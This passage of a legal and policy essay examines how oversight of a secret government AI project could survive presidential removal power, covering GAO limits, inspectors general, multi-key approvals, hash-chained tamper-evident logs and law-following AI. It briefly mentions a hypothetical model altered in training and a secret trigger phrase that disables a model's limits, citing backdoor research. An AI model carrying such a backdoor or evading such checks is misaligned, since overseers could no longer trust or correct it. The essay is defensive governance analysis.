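*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits what Congress can ask of the comptroller general. A 1985 law required the comptroller general to calculate how much to cut from federal programmes if the budget deficit was too large, and required the president to order those cuts. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two. It reasoned that interpreting a law in order to carry it out is executive work, and that an official whom Congress can remove answers to Congress. The comptroller general therefore "may not be entrusted with executive powers",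 according to the opinion as quoted by Just Security.

GAO could inspect an AI project and tell Congress that someone had tampered with a model, but Congress could not give the comptroller general the power to halt a model's training or approve its release.

Access to records is a more immediate obstacle. Agencies must give GAO the records it needs, and the comptroller general can go to court if they refuse. But section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code bars such a lawsuit over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president could try to keep GAO from examining a secret AI project with a single designation. The intelligence agencies have long maintained that the congressional intelligence committees should oversee them, so GAO depends largely on the agencies' cooperation. Even in an ordinary department, GAO has to ask for records and wait,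 whereas an inspector general can often search the agency's computer systems directly.

#### Who leads GAO

Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, replaced him in an acting capacity. On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to head GAO (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke a 1974 law by withholding money Congress had appropriated. In September 2026 it called the cancellation of $810 million illegal, and Ueland's superior, Russell Vought, responded that GAO had become "hyper partisan".

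By law, a ten-member commission from Congress recommends candidates to lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its last search took more than a year. This time members had 24 hours to suggest names, and leading Democrats called the process a "sham", according to *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026).

Ueland has relevant experience as a former staff director of the Senate Budget Committee and chief of staff to a Senate majority leader. Heckman and Newhouse (2026) quote him telling senators, "I'm not here as a plant." His promise of independence won over John Curtis, a Republican senator who had thought the nomination too partisan, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026).

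A Senate committee had approved Ueland's nomination by December 1. Heckman (2026) reports in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* that Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, was refusing to let the Senate confirm Ueland in a group vote with other nominees. Democrats, who gain control of the Senate in January, have promised a bipartisan search if the post is still open then.

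Whatever the Senate decides, the episode shows a weakness in relying on protection from removal, because a president who cannot dismiss a watchdog can still try to choose one. If the Senate confirmed Ueland in December 2026 and he proved biased, the law that protects GAO from presidents would help keep him in office until the end of 2041.

#### Moving inspectors general to Congress

Just Security proposes moving the inspectors general into the legislative branch, where the president could no longer dismiss them. Reporting to Congress would suit that position, but *Bowsher* would probably require them to give up arrests and search warrants. They would also no longer work inside the agency, so they would lose direct access to its files and its head. For a secret AI project, that loss could matter more than the protection from dismissal, because an inspector outside the department might never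 hear of the project.

Roberts anticipated another objection in *Slaughter* when he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, which argued that shielding officials from the president will "enhance Congress's own authority over the insulated activities". An inspector who answered to Congress might go easy on a president whose party controlled it and harass a president from the other party.

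Some members of Congress want to move oversight in the opposite direction. In July 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, offered the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*, which would abolish the council that coordinates the inspectors general. CREW, which campaigns on government ethics, says in *Oversight committee should reject legislation abolishing CIGIE* that the bill would transfer some of the council's functions to the White House budget office and eliminate the committee that investigates misconduct by inspectors general. Fifteen former inspectors general who had served under both parties opposed the bill, according to POGO's *Former IGs to Congress*.

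The present system does need repair. A month before Comer's amendment, *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that GAO had found flaws in how the government oversees its inspectors general. But the budget office is an odd choice to protect the system, because it withheld the council's money in 2025.

Another House bill would require the president to appoint an inspector general for the Executive Office of the President, which has none, and would limit the removal of inspectors general, according to the text on Congress.wiki. *Slaughter* casts doubt on the removal limits, and the president would still choose the person who investigates the president's staff.

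### Inspectors whom a court appoints

The Constitution allows Congress to let courts appoint inferior officers. A panel of judges could choose an inspector for an AI project, so a president would have no say in who got the job. The Supreme Court approved this method in *Morrison*, where judges had appointed the independent counsel.

*Slaughter* did not overrule *Morrison* but weakened its legal basis. The majority cited *Morrison* chiefly as evidence that the Court had abandoned *Humphrey's*. According to the Congressional Research Service, it may now be an open question whether a president can directly dismiss court-appointed officers too. The traditional rule would leave removal to the judges, as it did in 1839 for the clerk of a federal court, but that clerk worked for the judges, unlike an inspector general at the Defense Department.

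In *Morrison*, the Court also warned that Congress may not have judges make appointments that are incongruous with their normal work. Judges see prosecutors in court every week and can tell good ones from bad, but they have no comparable experience of AI projects.

Judicial appointment gives little protection by itself. In July 2025 federal judges in New Jersey appointed Desiree Grace as the state's US attorney, and the administration dismissed her the same day. A statute expressly lets the president remove US attorneys, so her case does not show what would happen to an inspector with for-cause protection. Supporters of judicial appointment also face the discouraging precedent of the independent counsel law, which Congress let expire in 1999 after both parties had complained of long and expensive investigations by prosecutors whom voters could not hold to account.

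### Shared approvals and tamper-evident logs

Some safeguards could be built into the project's own computer systems. Software could block a training run or the installation of a model until, say, three of five officials had each entered a separate key. The armed forces already require two people to be present for many tasks involving nuclear weapons. The four engineers in the invented project of spring 2027 could not have altered the model on their own if the keys had belonged to people in other offices who had to examine the training data before approving it.

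A president could replace officials who refused to enter their keys. Congress might want to give one key to someone outside the executive branch, but under *Bowsher* GAO may not hold it, because blocking a government programme is executive work. A company that helps build the model could hold a key under its contract. The president could not dismiss the company's staff, though the government might end the contract.

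A tamper-evident log makes it hard to rewrite a project's history. Each entry contains a short code, called a hash, calculated from the previous entry. If anyone changes even one character of an old entry, its code and every later code change. Every evening the project sends the latest code to Congress. If an engineer deletes the record of a training run from March 10 and recalculates the rest of the log, the new codes will not match the ones Congress already holds.

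The codes reveal nothing about what the project is doing, so the usual secrecy argument against sharing information with Congress is weak here. The rule also doesn't limit the power to dismiss anyone. But a log shows only whether someone has changed the record since Congress received the code. Someone still has to compare the log with the machines, because the log cannot show that an entry was true when the engineer wrote it or that the project had no unlogged computers.

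### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in settings such as government should be built to serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. By agents, they mean systems that do computer-based work as well as human experts. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". It might obey most laws most of the time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but would still commit a crime when the benefit to its user outweighed the risk.

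Human officials have a personal reason to refuse illegal orders. Jack Goldsmith, who led the 2004 review of the NSA's surveillance programme, called the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check" (quoted in O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, 2025). Because an AI agent cannot go to prison, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to make lawfulness a condition of funding. An agency would have to prove, by a specified test, that its AI agents follow the law before deploying them.

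Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each legal rule into computer code. *Law-Following AI* argues that this is no longer necessary because current models can read statutes and court decisions directly. It gives priority to core parts of constitutional and criminal law rather than requiring perfect obedience to every law, and would let an AI agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal.

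This design has an advantage after *Slaughter* because it does not depend on protecting any official from dismissal. The harder legal question is who decides what the law means. Under Trump's order of February 2025, the president's and attorney general's interpretations bind every executive branch employee. An agent that accepted those interpretations as final would have gone along with the surveillance programme in 2001, since the Office of Legal Counsel had approved it. But if the agent relied on its own reading, it could overrule an elected president because of choices made by its unelected trainers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether such a requirement would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law. They think there are good arguments that it would not, but want the case to be "airtight" before the current Court hears it.

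The military's rule on unlawful orders offers a partial answer. Soldiers must refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful, but are generally expected to obey one whose legality is doubtful. An AI agent could likewise refuse only when a statute or court ruling plainly forbids the act, and otherwise comply while recording its doubts for an inspector. Such an agent would refuse to help assassinate a president's rival. In 2001 it would probably have carried out the surveillance, but recorded that the legal opinion had ignored part of the relevant statute, nearly two years before Patrick Philbin noticed the omission.

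Existing law may also be a poor guide for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when people take them become harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or scale. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. Even O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology only as "plausibly desirable".

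The easiest way to defeat a law-following model is to retrain it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that engineers could also build in a secret phrase that switches its limits off. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments suggest that an official test might miss such a phrase. Changes to the model therefore need to be approved by more than one person and reliably logged, so that nobody can secretly alter it after it passes the test.

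### Three versions of one statute

Suppose Congress creates an inspector for a secret AI project at the Defense Department. Three months into the job, the inspector finds signs that someone altered the model in the last stage of training, and opens an investigation. A week later, on day 1 of this example, the president dismisses the inspector by email, without notice. What happens next depends on which of three versions of the law Congress passed.

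- **Longer notice.** The statute copies current law for inspectors general but requires 90 days' notice to Congress.
- **Deposited files.** The office also deposits encrypted files with the intelligence committees every week, the project sends them its log codes every evening, and a career deputy takes over automatically.
- **Automatic pause.** The statute contains everything in the deposited-files version. It also forbids spending on new training or deployment for 45 days after any removal, while models already in use keep running.

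The table assumes that the president ignores the notice period but that officials obey the rest of the statute.

| Version | What Congress knows on day 2 | What the project can do on day 2 | What Congress knows on day 30 | What the project can do on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer notice | Perhaps only that the inspector has gone | Everything it could do before | What the office was working on, in the acting inspector's words | Everything; the altered model may be in use |
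| Deposited files | The allegation and the evidence, up to a week old | Everything it could do before | The evidence, any testimony the committees have taken, and whether anyone has rewritten the log | Everything, but changes to old records will show |
| Automatic pause | The same as with deposited files | Run existing models, but not train or deploy new ones | The same as with deposited files | The same as on day 2, until day 46 |

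Under the longer-notice version, the acting inspector has until day 16 to describe the unfinished work. The committees would then have to start their own inquiry from a summary, and the project might already have replaced the model. If the files have been deposited, the committees can call the engineers to a closed hearing in the first week. But they would need a majority willing to call it, and the project could continue in the meantime.

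Only the automatic pause slows the project down, and it would face the most serious constitutional challenge. The president's lawyers would call it a penalty for using a constitutional power. The pause would apply even if the inspector were incompetent or had leaked secrets, and a 45-day delay could be dangerous if a rival country were close behind. Defenders could answer that Congress need not fund the project at all, and that no official outside the president's control decides when the pause begins or ends. It is hard to predict which argument would win. A waiver for emergencies would make the pause easier to defend, but the president would decide what counted as an emergency.

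The president could also order the project to continue anyway. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available, which would give the project's managers a personal reason to refuse. But the attorney general decides whether to prosecute, and the president can pardon the managers.

Deposits of files would be harder for the president to undo, because the committees would already hold copies on day 1. A careful president would therefore act before the inspector had found anything, by stopping the deposits or keeping the inspector away from the computers. If the log codes failed to arrive one evening, the committees would know by the next morning that something was wrong.
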